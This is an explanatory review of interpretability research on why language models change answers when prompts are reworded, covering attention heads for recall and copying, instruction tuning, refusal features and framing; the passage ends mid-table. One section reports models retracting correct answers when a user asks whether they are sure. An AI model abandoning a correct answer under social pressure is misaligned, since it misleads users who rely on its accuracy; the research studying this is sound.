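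Dotsinski and colleagues changed the unfinished sentence into a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". In GPT-2 small, 49.8% of answers were the memorized ones, compared with 5% in the original format. The logit of the copied answer fell by about 20%, and the average logits of the two answers became almost equal. In Pythia-6.9B, the memorized answer had the higher average logit. The two formats used different sets of prompts, so the difference between the percentages isn't the share of answers that flipped, but copying clearly relied on the sentence being repeated.

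Changing the first word of the prompt had a smaller effect. GPT-2 small gave the memorized answer 6.4% of the time after "Assess" and 1.9% after "Review". The two words differ slightly in meaning, which makes these changes harder to classify as flips. Scaling heads L10H7 and L11H10 by 5 raised the rates to 49% after "Assess" and 31% after "Review", which widened the gap. A head's influence on the answer therefore depends on wording elsewhere in the prompt, and an intervention that works with one wording may be much less effective with another.

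These results support a central part of the near-tie hypothesis, that a rewording can weaken copying and thereby change the answer even when it preserves the claim. They do not show that the answers were close before the rewording, because changing a sentence's structure may be a large disturbance even when it hardly changes the meaning.

### Newer and instruction-tuned models

Specialized heads were harder to find in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024. Dotsinski and colleagues identified one head that strongly favored the copied answer and two that contributed most to the memorized one. Disabling the copying head, or scaling the other two by 5, raised the share of memorized answers only from 15% to 22%. About half of the final logit for each answer appeared in the last layer, and the researchers could not explain why. Either these functions are spread over more heads in this model, or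 direct logit attribution missed the important ones.

Other studies have had more success with groups of heads. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* reports that pruning heads raised the use of memory by 44.0% or the use of the prompt by 38.5%, depending on the heads chosen. However, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* disputes the division into memory heads and context heads. It argues that one head can contribute to both functions, which it calls "superposition".

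Campregher and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-6.9B. One head, L24H5, favored the copied answer when the answer was a location and the memorized answer when it was a language. Its contribution to the margin averaged only 0.03 logits over all prompts, but the standard deviation was 0.78. A search for heads with large average effects would miss it, even though it could decide the answer to a prompt on which the two candidates were nearly tied.

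In the two-mechanism model, an attention head shared by both mechanisms makes the answer less likely to flip if a disturbance strengthens or weakens both mechanisms together, but more likely to flip if the head switches from supporting one mechanism to supporting the other.

#### Does instruction tuning replace the mechanisms?

Results from base models might not apply to the models most people use, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Each prompt made a false claim, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and then repeated the sentence without its last word.

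After tuning, the rate at which the models followed the false statement fell from 68% to 26% in Llama, from 65% to 22% in Qwen and from 87% to 37% in Gemma. But the tuned models followed the falsehood on 88% to 99% of prompts when a longer passage supported it with invented evidence. That passage differs from the original statement in more than wording, since it also repeats the false answer three to five times.

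Largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning. Pandere and colleagues ranked the heads by how much a small change in each head's output affected the margin, then ablated the top five on each side. Ablating five heads that favored the prompt reduced the base models' tendency to follow it by 31 percentage points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. In the tuned models, the reductions were 10, 12 and 34 points, partly because these models followed the prompt less often to begin with. Ablating random groups of five heads from the same part of the network had almost no effect on average.

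This is better causal evidence than earlier studies of single heads provided, because it covers three model families and includes a random control. It also suggests the mechanisms found in base models are relevant to the tuned models people use. But the models have only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and about 70% of the prompts for Llama and Qwen were about athletes and their sports. The researchers also gave the tuned models plain text to continue, without the chat format these models normally receive.

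The effect doesn't go in the same direction in every model family. *Memory vs. Context?* compared base and further-trained versions of models across six kinds of fact. Further training lowered the share of memorized answers by an average of 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 models but raised it by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. Pandere and colleagues found that an earlier generation of Qwen relied more on memory after tuning.

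#### Larger effects of wording

The same 31-model study kept the false statement about a capital fixed and varied only the wording of the question that followed it. The standard wording was "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and the alternatives included the unfinished sentences "The capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

| Model | Memorized answers with the standard question | With "Of course, the capital of…" |
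|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 95.2% |

At least 95% of the 2,000 prompts must therefore have changed answer in Qwen3-14B. Even without "Of course", the unfinished sentence produced memorized answers 71% of the time in that model. In GPT-2 models, by contrast, the largest difference between wordings was 7 to 16 percentage points. Within the Pythia family, it grew from 23 points in the smallest model tested to 90 in the largest. Newer models are not necessarily more stable when the wording changes.

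"Of course" arguably changes the question slightly, since it suggests that the answer is common knowledge. This is less of a concern for the bare sentence. In either case, the results fit the idea that the wording changes the balance between recall and copying. They are harder to explain by near-ties between the two answers. If almost every answer flips, then either almost every prompt was close to a tie or the change in wording moved the margin a long way. The second explanation is more plausible, and it means that how close the answers originally were matters little.

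Irrelevant text can have effects of a similar size. The study inserted a 128-token passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. Copied answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fell by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the base version of Ministral-3 3B. When the passage came before the false statement, the rate in Pythia-2.8B was 41%. Pythia-2.8B therefore copied more when the statement was further from the question, whereas a simple account of induction heads would predict less copying. Competition between recall and copying is consistent with all of these results, but it does not predict whether an irrelevant passage will increase or decrease copying in a given model.

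The study also shows that a model can copy an answer without any competition. GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not say who wrote the books in the dataset, even without a false statement. When such a model copies a false author, little or no recall competes with the copying. Capitals and official languages are better test cases, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters answered at least 85% of those questions correctly when nothing contradicted the fact.

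*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* takes a different approach to isolating the choice between memory and the prompt. It uses pairs of prompts that contain the same false statement and question and differ only in an instruction, such as "Only listen to the context". Any internal difference between the two runs should then relate to the choice of source. The instruction also changes which answer is right, so a change of answer here is not a flip, but the design is still useful for finding internal states that a rewording might disturb by accident.

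### How close were the answers?

All of these studies rely mainly on win rates, the share of prompts on which one answer beats the other. A win rate doesn't include the margin by which an answer wins. Suppose a model favors the memorized answer on half the prompts and the copied answer on the rest, so the win rate is 50%. A disturbance that moved each margin by 1 could flip answers if the margins were all 0.1, but not if they were all 5.

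Average logits have the same limitation. In Dotsinski and colleagues' question format, GPT-2 small gave 2,158 memorized answers and 2,171 copied ones, and the average logits were almost equal. Those averages could come from thousands of near-ties, or from two groups of clear decisions that cancel out. *Memory vs. Context?* tracks the gap between the answers from layer to layer, but also averages it over prompts. The published results of these studies include win rates and averages, but not the distribution of margins needed to count the near-ties.

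Pandere and colleagues state that the effect of instruction tuning is "not an artifact of near-ties". They cite a second measure, based on comparing the log-probabilities of the two answers, which agreed with the first to within 2.6 percentage points. But the second measure is also a win rate, so the two could agree even if every margin were tiny. The check shows that the result does not depend on how the researchers scored the answers, but it does not show how close those answers were.

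Campregher and colleagues' scaling results allow a rough estimate of how far the copied answer led the memorized one in GPT-2 small. L10H7 and L11H10 together lower the copied answer's logit by about 2.2 on average. Doubling their attention to the copied word should lower it by roughly another 2.2, if one ignores normalization and the response of later layers. With the original wording, doubling raised the number of memorized answers from 412 to 1,377, so about 10% of the remaining 9,588 prompts switched. On this estimate, the copied answer led by less than about 2 logits on around one prompt in ten, and by more on most of the others.

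In the same calculation with other wordings, doubling the heads' attention switched about 35% of the remaining prompts when the false statement began with "Consider", but fewer than 1% when both sentences began with "Many people know". The number of answers close to a tie therefore depends heavily on the prompt's wording, even for the same set of facts.

The estimate also suggests how strong a rewording can be. Adding "Consider" to the false statement switched more prompts than doubling the heads' attention did, so if the doubling moved the margins by about 2 logits, the rewording must have moved many of them by more than that. In some of the prompts that flipped, "Google" may therefore have started with a large lead. These prompts would be near-ties only relative to this unusually strong disturbance, and with greedy decoding or at low temperatures the model would have given the same answer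 to the original prompt almost every time.

A more direct test would record the margin for each prompt before rewording it, then check whether the answers that flipped were the ones with small margins. These data are easy to collect in open models.

Counterfactual prompts are also limited because people who reword a question do not usually insert a false statement first. If a model gives different answers to two neutral versions of a question, both answers may come from its training data. Researchers call this intra-memory conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out that many studies have examined conflicts between memory and the prompt, but cites only two notable earlier studies of conflicts within memory. It also notes that learning from the prompt involves behavior such as that of induction heads, which is absent when the prompt supplies no information to use. The heads that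 copy or suppress "Google" may therefore have little to do with flips when "Google" is not in the prompt.

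## Other rivalries that change the answer

Near-ties can explain flips on prompts without a false statement only if mechanisms other than recall and copying also oppose each other. Researchers have found candidates in four situations: when a user asks whether the model is sure, when the model could either answer or decline, when it looks up one item in a long list, and when a text gives two values for the same thing. Only the research on the first situation measured how often a model changed its answer.

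### Asking the model whether it is sure

Models often retract a correct answer when a user questions it. Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, cite an earlier experiment in which models changed their answers 46% of the time on average when challenged. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the attention heads responsible.

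They adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that the sentence answers. After the model answered correctly, they asked whether it was sure, told it to reply only "yes" or "no", and counted each "No" as a flip. These flips differ a little from those discussed so far, because the model withdraws its answer without giving another, and the follow-up question may itself suggest that something is wrong. But the right answer to the original question stays the same.

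Weak retrieval is probably not the main reason for the retractions. Retrieval heads copy the needle into the answer, and *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) showed that masking (ablating) them severely damages a model's ability to find the needle, while masking random heads does much less harm. But when Singha Roy and colleagues masked up to 30 of the top retrieval heads, the share of "Yes" replies fell by about as much as when they masked random heads.

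They next searched for heads that attended strongly to the word "yes" or "no" when the model wrongly replied "No". They ranked the heads on 540 prompts and tested them on 400 others, which used five new needles.

| Heads masked | "Yes" replies |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| Top 5 | 82.5% |
| Top 10 | 78.0% |
| Top 15 | 72.8% |
| Top 20 | 54.0% |

In the paper's best result, flips fell from 32.5% of replies to 17.5%. The paper calls this a 15% reduction, but it is a drop of 15 percentage points, or nearly half. Masking 20 heads made the model less stable than masking none, so only a small set of heads is useful to mask.

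These results are good evidence that the heads influence flips, but weak evidence of two opposing groups, because the masked set combined heads that attended to "yes" with heads that attended to "no". Singha Roy and colleagues also tried a narrower set of heads that attended to "no" when the model retracted its answer but not when it kept it. If a distinct mechanism promoted "No", masking these heads should have raised the share of "Yes" replies a great deal. Masking ten of them raised it by only 1.3 points, or about five replies out of 400.

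Masking might also have made the model say "Yes" to everything. As a control, the researchers put wrong answers into the conversation history, so that "No" became the correct reply. The model replied "No" every time, with or without masking. But masking could still have shifted the model toward "Yes" by too little to change any of these replies.

Tests on ordinary benchmarks suggest that some such shift occurred, because masking also made the model slightly more likely to stand by its wrong answers. Masking made the model stand by correct answers more often on two easy benchmarks, ArcEasy and OpenBookQA, slightly more often on CommonsenseQA and SycophancyEval, and less often on MathQA, the hardest of the five. The accuracy of its first answers hardly changed.

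The paper does not report the margin between "Yes" and "No", although this is easy to measure for a one-word reply. Without it, readers can't tell whether the 60 additional "Yes" replies came from prompts that had been close to a tie.

### Answering or declining

The opposition is clearer when a model must either answer a question or say that it doesn't know. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied this choice in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model did not recognize the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it apologized that it could find no record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

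To trace the difference, they built a replacement model that imitates the original's MLP blocks with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept. They mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others, then tested the map by changing the same features in the original model.

In the Batkin prompt, features related to sports promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them, and the model apologizes. The "can't answer" features are active by default because the chat format alone activates them, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. In the Jordan prompt, features for known people and known answers inhibit them.

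This arrangement differs from the two-mechanism model, in which each side adds to its own answer. Recognizing Jordan can change the outcome by weakening the alternative, without adding anything to the logit of "Basketball". Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering has 5 logits of support and declining has 8 by default. If recognition removes 4 from declining, the model answers with a margin of 1. If a rewording makes recognition 30% weaker, it removes only 2.8, and the model declines with a margin of 0.2. A breakdown of the final logits would show a change in the support for declining, although the cause was a change in recognition.

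The intervention results mostly matched the map. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the features for unfamiliar names in the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline to answer, which Lindsey and colleagues had not expected. They also had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal activity. As with the reversed memory head in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the effects of such strong interventions are not evidence that the competing mechanisms were nearly tied.

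A model can also recognize a name without knowing the answer to the question. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and strongly inhibiting them made the model decline. When the question was about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, none of these features were active and the model declined. Activating them made it invent an answer, and the effect grew with stronger activation.

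Partly familiar names are therefore a plausible place to look for near-ties, since recognition may be barely strong enough to keep the model from declining. The study didn't test this, as it neither reworded the Karpathy question nor counted how often the model declined. The inhibition also had to be substantial, which suggests that this answer was not close to flipping.

In only one example from the study does the model do something that resembles a flip. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". This prompt tests the same fact as the direct question, and removing the chat format removes one of the inputs that activate the "can't answer" features. But an unfinished sentence is also more likely to elicit a guess than a direct question is.

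*Do I Know This Entity?* reached a similar conclusion with a different tool, sparse autoencoders, which extract interpretable directions from a model's internal states. Some of these directions indicate whether the model recognizes a person or a film. Steering along them made the model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The directions came from a base model but also affected refusals in the chat version, which fits Pandere and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning largely keeps existing mechanisms.

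There is thus good evidence that recognition can switch a model between answering and declining, but it is less certain how often recognition decides the outcome in practice. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

### Finding the right item in a list

Mechanisms that normally cooperate can also become rivals. Suppose a prompt states that "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and then asks what Tim loves. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models have three ways of retrieving "tea":

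- **Positional:** The model works out that Tim is in the fourth clause and retrieves the item from that clause.
- **Lexical:** The model uses the name "Tim" to find the item that goes with it.
- **Reflexive:** The model follows a pointer that originates at "tea" and leads back to it.

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the question is "Who loves tea?" Attention only carries information forward through the text, so the position of "Tim" can't contain anything about the later word "tea". But attention can carry a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea", and the model can follow it back when the question mentions tea.

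All three mechanisms lead to the same answer on an ordinary prompt, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used activation patching to make them disagree. They ran the model on a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Ann, and copied the residual stream at the last position into the run on the first prompt. The copied state indicates the second clause, the name "Ann" and a pointer to "pie". In the first prompt, the second clause contains "jam", Ann's item is "ale", and the pointer leads to "pie", so the model's answer shows which mechanism determined it.

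With 20 clauses in the prompt, the positional mechanism determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B's answers. Its signal there was blurred, so the model often chose an item from a nearby clause. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favored one specific item. The pattern recurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

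#### Predicting the answers from all three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the model's answers by adding the three signals. Their score for the item in clause i is

score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + [lexical weight, if i = l] + [reflexive weight, if i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate, respectively. N is a bell curve centered on p, with weight w and a width σ that depends on p. Each mechanism can indicate any of 20 clauses, which gives 8,000 combinations. The researchers ran 150 patching experiments for each combination and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations and used 15% for the final test.

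The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. Each clause in this test contained three items, and the question could ask for any of them.

| Signals included | Question asks for first item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
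| No reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, without blur | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| None (all items equally likely) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The combination predicts the answers very well. The positional mechanism without blur, which was the prevailing explanation, predicts them less accurately than treating all items as equally likely. Of the four situations, this one has the best quantitative evidence that several mechanisms jointly determine an answer.

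The fit provides limited evidence about flips. Its probabilities cover only the 20 items that could answer the question, not the model's whole vocabulary, and averaging them over many prompts hides any near-ties. The signals are also not fully independent. For example, when the lexical and positional mechanisms indicated nearby clauses, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional one weaker.

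#### From patching to ordinary prompts

Patching forced the mechanisms to disagree, but on ordinary prompts they should agree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two of them indicate the same item, the model consistently chose it. In one of their tests, the model answered 98% of questions correctly before any intervention, so competition could have caused few errors.

Near-ties on ordinary prompts would more likely come from the blurred positional signal. In the middle of a long list, this signal supports neighboring items almost as much as the right one, so a correct answer depends on the lexical or reflexive signal. Adding irrelevant sentences between the clauses, up to 500 tokens at a time, weakened the lexical mechanism and blurred the positional one further. This should shrink the right item's lead without changing the question. The paper reports how the filler changed the effects of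 patching, but not whether it changed the model's answers without patching.

Rewording had less effect. For each of two tasks, the researchers wrote 12 phrasings for the clauses, such as "is stored in" and "ended up in", and mixed them at random. The balance between the mechanisms stayed practically the same. This is modest evidence that small wording changes don't routinely upset this balance, although individual answers could still have changed.

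### Statements that contradict each other

When a text gives two values for the same thing, a model needs a rule for choosing between them. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) tested whether the training data determines which rule a model learns. They trained 75 small transformers, each with 26 million parameters, on an artificial language.

A rough equivalent in English would be a text with three statements that a box contains a key, followed later by one statement that it contains a coin. Unrelated statements surround these, and a question at the end asks what the box contains. The right answer is always the latest value. In the training data, the latest value always appeared once and the older one was repeated, so "choose the most recent value" and "choose the rarest value" both always gave the right answer. Liao and Liang trained three models with different random seeds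 in each of 25 settings, which varied the number of repetitions and the distance between the last update and the question. All 75 models reached at least 99.9% accuracy.

To tell the rules apart, they edited the texts so that the older value appeared once and the newer one several times. The latest statement stayed the same, so the right answer did too. They measured how far the edit moved the margin between the two values. The margin should move toward the older value if the model relies on rarity, toward the newer value if it adds up evidence from repetitions, and not at all if it uses only recency.

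Models trained on the same kind of data responded very differently to the edit. In one setting, the edit favored the older value on 9.8% of test documents in the first model, 47.7% in the second and 97.7% in the third. The three models differed by more than 30 percentage points in 13 of the 25 settings. Repeating a run with the same seed reproduced the training loss exactly, so rounding errors did not cause these differences.

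The response to the edit could also change late in training. In one model, the edit favored the older value on 34% of documents at step 10,000 and on 86% at step 12,000, while accuracy stayed at 100%.

The timing of learning was more consistent. Models learned to look up the right value earlier when the training texts repeated the older value more often. Before that, many copied whichever value stood at a fixed distance from the end. The right value could be at any of three distances, so this shortcut could be right only a third of the time. In 32 of the 75 runs, a test at this stage would have suggested that repetition strengthened the older value against the newer one, even though the model could not yet look up any value.

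Liao and Liang measured changes in the margin, not whether the answer changed, and many of the changes were small. When the older value appeared three times, the median change in the models trained with the first seed was less than 0.1 logits in every setting. A change of that size could flip an answer only if the margin was already extremely small. In one of the settings with 16 repetitions, the median was 1.8 logits in one model and 0.1 in another. The study also doesn't show that both rules operate at once inside a single model, so it is not direct evidence of competition.

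Two models can learn from the same kind of data and reach the same accuracy, yet respond differently when the cues disagree. A mechanism that causes flips in one model may therefore be absent from another, so findings about particular heads may not generalize. Liao and Liang expect this problem only where the training data favors neither rule.

Some patterns recur across training runs. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined nine variants of Pythia-160M that differed in random seed, data order or initial weights. On a two-choice test involving a repeated name, all nine fell below 50% accuracy at a certain stage of training, averaging 27.7%. Replacing the second occurrence of the name moved the margin toward the right answer in every variant, by about 1.1 logits on average.

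## The case for a weakly engaged task

A model has to represent the task before it can recall or copy an answer. "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" should both be completed with "Tokyo", but only the first names the task. According to the weak-engagement view, rewording a prompt changes the answer mainly by changing how strongly the model represents the task. If that representation is too weak, the model fails to retrieve a fact it has learned and outputs some other continuation instead. This can happen without an equally strong competing mechanism.

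Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence for this view. They studied 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and translating words into German. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared instruction-based prompts, which describe the task, with example-based prompts, which only demonstrate it. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of antonym questions varied by up to a factor of four between prompts.

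### Attention heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head to see which words that head promotes. Given "The capital city of Japan is", head 25 in layer 16 promotes "cities", "towns" and the Chinese word for "city", but not "Tokyo". The same head promotes "cities" when the prompt is "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". That prompt doesn't contain "city" or "capital", so the head can't simply be copying from the prompt. For a prompt about which company produces the Mini E, the head promotes "companies".

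To find such lexical task heads systematically, the researchers wrote a list of descriptive words for each task. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the list, and it qualifies for a prompting style if it qualifies on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. These thresholds are lenient, since a head that qualifies on one prompt in ten counts as much as one that qualifies on every prompt. The choice of words is also subjective, although lists written by other language models identified comparable heads. The method would miss any head that represents the task in a form that doesn't translate into words.

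On average, instructions and examples shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. By contrast, earlier work found that instructions and examples mostly used different heads for function vectors, another kind of task representation. The heads that produce function vectors are also largely distinct from lexical task heads, so a model has more than one way of representing a task.

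### From the task to the answer

Other heads, which Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads, promote the answer itself. These heads recall "Tokyo" from memory, unlike the heads of the same name that copy a hidden sentence out of a long text. "Japan" alone can bring up "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". In the proposed explanation, the lexical task heads narrow these associations down by signaling "city", and the retrieval heads then promote "Tokyo" more strongly.

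The researchers tested this with activation patching. They averaged the outputs of the lexical task heads over many prompts about capitals, scaled the averages and inserted them into the bare prompt "Japan:". Averaging removes most of the information about any particular country, so the patch should supply the task ("name the capital") but not the answer ("Tokyo"). Accuracy rose whether the averages came from prompts with instructions or prompts with examples. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share many heads.

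Patching recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. These heads therefore carry most of the information the model needs for some tasks, but for others most of it must be elsewhere.

In a test with computer code, the effect depended on how much the researchers strengthened heads that name "Python" while the model was working on a JavaScript problem. A small increase made no difference, a moderate one made the model write Python 90% of the time, and too large an increase made it just repeat "Python".

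### Why some prompts fail

Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads than prompts that failed, and the heads' outputs were larger on average. Adding examples makes these heads more active, and in 14 of the 17 tasks it also raised accuracy along with the number of active heads or the strength of their outputs. This correlation could have other explanations. For instance, an unclear prompt might weaken the heads and separately make the answer harder to retrieve.

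The repair experiment is better evidence. Yang and colleagues corrected some of the model's wrong answers by replacing the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. As they increased the scaling, more retrieval heads promoted the right answer, and each added more to that answer's logit. The task heads therefore influence the answer at least partly through retrieval, as the explanation predicts.

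It is less certain that weak task heads caused the original failures. Accuracy on the selected prompts started at zero, so no intervention could have lowered it. A strong enough task signal might also compensate for a different problem, such as a poorly memorized fact. The repair shows that strengthening the task signal is enough to correct some answers, but not that the signal was unusually weak before.

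### When an example suggests another task

One of the paper's prompts is "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name the producer. The Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, is a Dodge, but the model answered "America".

The Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea is both its producer and its country of origin, so the example fits two tasks. Only the producer task fits both examples, because Apple isn't a country, so "Dodge" is still the best answer. But the ambiguity makes this a less clear case of an answer flip than a change from "developed" to "created".

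Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing this ambiguous example with prompts containing clear ones, such as "Gmail: Google". Both sets contained questions about the same products and had the same number of examples. The ambiguous prompts activated fewer heads for the producer task, and activated them less strongly, while heads for the country task became more active. The researchers found the same pattern in a task involving lists of numbers.

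The paper calls these analyses exploratory and the evidence initial. The comparison shows that one task's signal weakens as the other's strengthens, but not that this change produced the answer "America". It also measures only the activity of the heads, so it doesn't show how close "Dodge" and "America" were as answers.

The model can also fail on the Bluesmobile without a second task. It sometimes answers "The Blues Brothers", a free association from the car to the film. On the weak-engagement view, this happens because the producer task is too weakly engaged to override the association.

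### Rival explanation or earlier competition?

An invented calculation helps to separate these two failures. Let t be the strength of the producer task and u the strength of the country task, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that the producer task at full strength adds 6 logits to "Dodge", and the country task at full strength adds 5 to "America". Then

margin of "Dodge" over "America" = 6t − 5u

| Situation | Producer task (t) | Country task (u) | Margin |
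|---|---|---|---|
| Clear examples | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| Producer task weakens | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Country task strengthens | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Both happen | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

It takes both changes together to flip the answer. This is still competition, but it is between tasks and begins before the model has retrieved the candidate answers. The original answer doesn't have to be fragile for this to happen. A margin of 4.4 is large, and the answer flips because the new example changes both tasks a great deal.

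Suppose free association always gives "The Blues Brothers" 3 logits. Its rival's lead is then 6t − 3, and the answer flips when t falls below 0.5. Because the association doesn't change, the strength of the producer task would be enough to predict the flip. One could still describe this as competition, since some set of heads must supply the 3 logits.

The weak-engagement view is therefore an upstream version of the competition account if a second task gains strength, but a rival to it if only the intended task changes. The repair experiments can't distinguish these cases, because strengthening the producer task would help in both. Silencing the country heads should help when the model answers "America" but do little when it answers "The Blues Brothers".

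### What one added word does

A word such as "banana" at the end of a question doesn't suggest a second task or a particular wrong answer. If it still makes the model fail, interference with the original task is a natural explanation. Shimgekar and colleagues tested this on 900 questions, 300 each from ARC-Easy (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MMLU (academic subjects). They appended polite words, random words or insults of three strengths, with a pool of 100 words per category. In the main experiment, the models could output only one token.

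| Model | One token: no added word | Polite word | Random word | Strongest insults | Free-form: no added word | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7% | 63.3% | 60.3% | 62.0% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1% | 59.9% | 45.9% | 46.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4% | 19.9% | 15.7% | 15.6% | 13.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.0% | 24.8% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 30.8% | 30.4% |
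| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9% | 32.3% | 30.4% | 30.8% | 38.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.1% | 11.8% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 18.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7% | 24.6% | 25.1% | 26.1% | 39.1% | 38.3% |

With one-token answers, random words lowered accuracy in all seven models, although the drop in Llama-3.2-1B was not statistically significant. Random words also lowered accuracy more than mild insults did in every model except Qwen2.5-7B, so an unpleasant tone can't fully explain the drops. Gemini's loss came mainly from arithmetic, where its accuracy fell from 82% to 53%. These are net changes, so they may understate how many answers flipped.

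Most of the effect disappeared with free-form answers. Across the seven models and five word categories, the number of statistically significant comparisons fell from 24 of 35 to 4. Gemini's loss from random words shrank from 13 percentage points to less than 2. The one-token format may therefore have created many of the apparent flips. Qwen2.5-7B is the main exception, still losing about 4 points.

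#### Core and variant nodes

To look for internal changes, Shimgekar and colleagues used attribution graphs to map features in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each question, Shimgekar's team ranked the features, or nodes, by how much their activity varied with the added word. They called the most stable quarter "core" nodes and the most variable quarter "variant" nodes.

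On ARC-Easy, random words increased the activity of variant nodes by 155% and their influence on the answer by 55%. The activity of core nodes fell by 32% and their influence by 26%, but neither decrease was statistically significant. Core nodes still had almost twice as much influence as variant nodes. Only moderate and strong insults significantly reduced the activity and influence of core nodes.

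Variant nodes increase partly because the researchers defined them as nodes that respond to the added words. Many also represent little more than the word itself. When a random word was appended, the most active feature in Gemma-2-2B for three sample questions was one associated with "banana" and "monkey". Such a feature shows that the model processed the word, but it does not show that the word interfered with the task.

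The MMLU results are also hard to attribute to variant nodes. Adding random words lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on those questions from 32% to 20% and Llama-3.2-1B's from 11% to 7%, but the influence of variant nodes fell by 19% across the three models in the graph analysis. The influence of core nodes fell by 43%, which fits a weakly engaged task better than a competing signal from the added word. However, neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers caution against treating attribution graphs as definitive causal explanations.

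### Choosing the right option or rejecting the wrong ones

A rewording can also change how the prompt presents a choice without changing the topic or the facts. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent change of wording raised the share of responses that chose option B from 4.3% to 68.8%. Each version received 1,640 responses from several model families. As with the reworded questions about capitals, near-ties are unlikely to explain so large a shift. But the study is observational, so its results don't establish the internal cause.

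In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for that cause in multiple-choice questions. They told Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B to reason step by step, and to pick the correct options in one condition and the wrong options in the other. The question, the four options and the right answer stayed the same, and the models decoded greedily. The test covered 4,607 MMLU questions and 1,015 Chinese medical questions.

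The researchers ended each prompt with a token that the models had never seen in training. The token has no meaning of its own, but its position can collect information from the rest of the prompt. They then ran both versions of a question and replaced the residual stream at this token in one run with the state from the other. They did this in layers 11–20 of Qwen and 21–40 of GLM, where the states from the two framings differed most clearly.

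| Model and test | Accuracy when picking correct options | Accuracy when picking wrong options | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
| Qwen, medical | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM, medical | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

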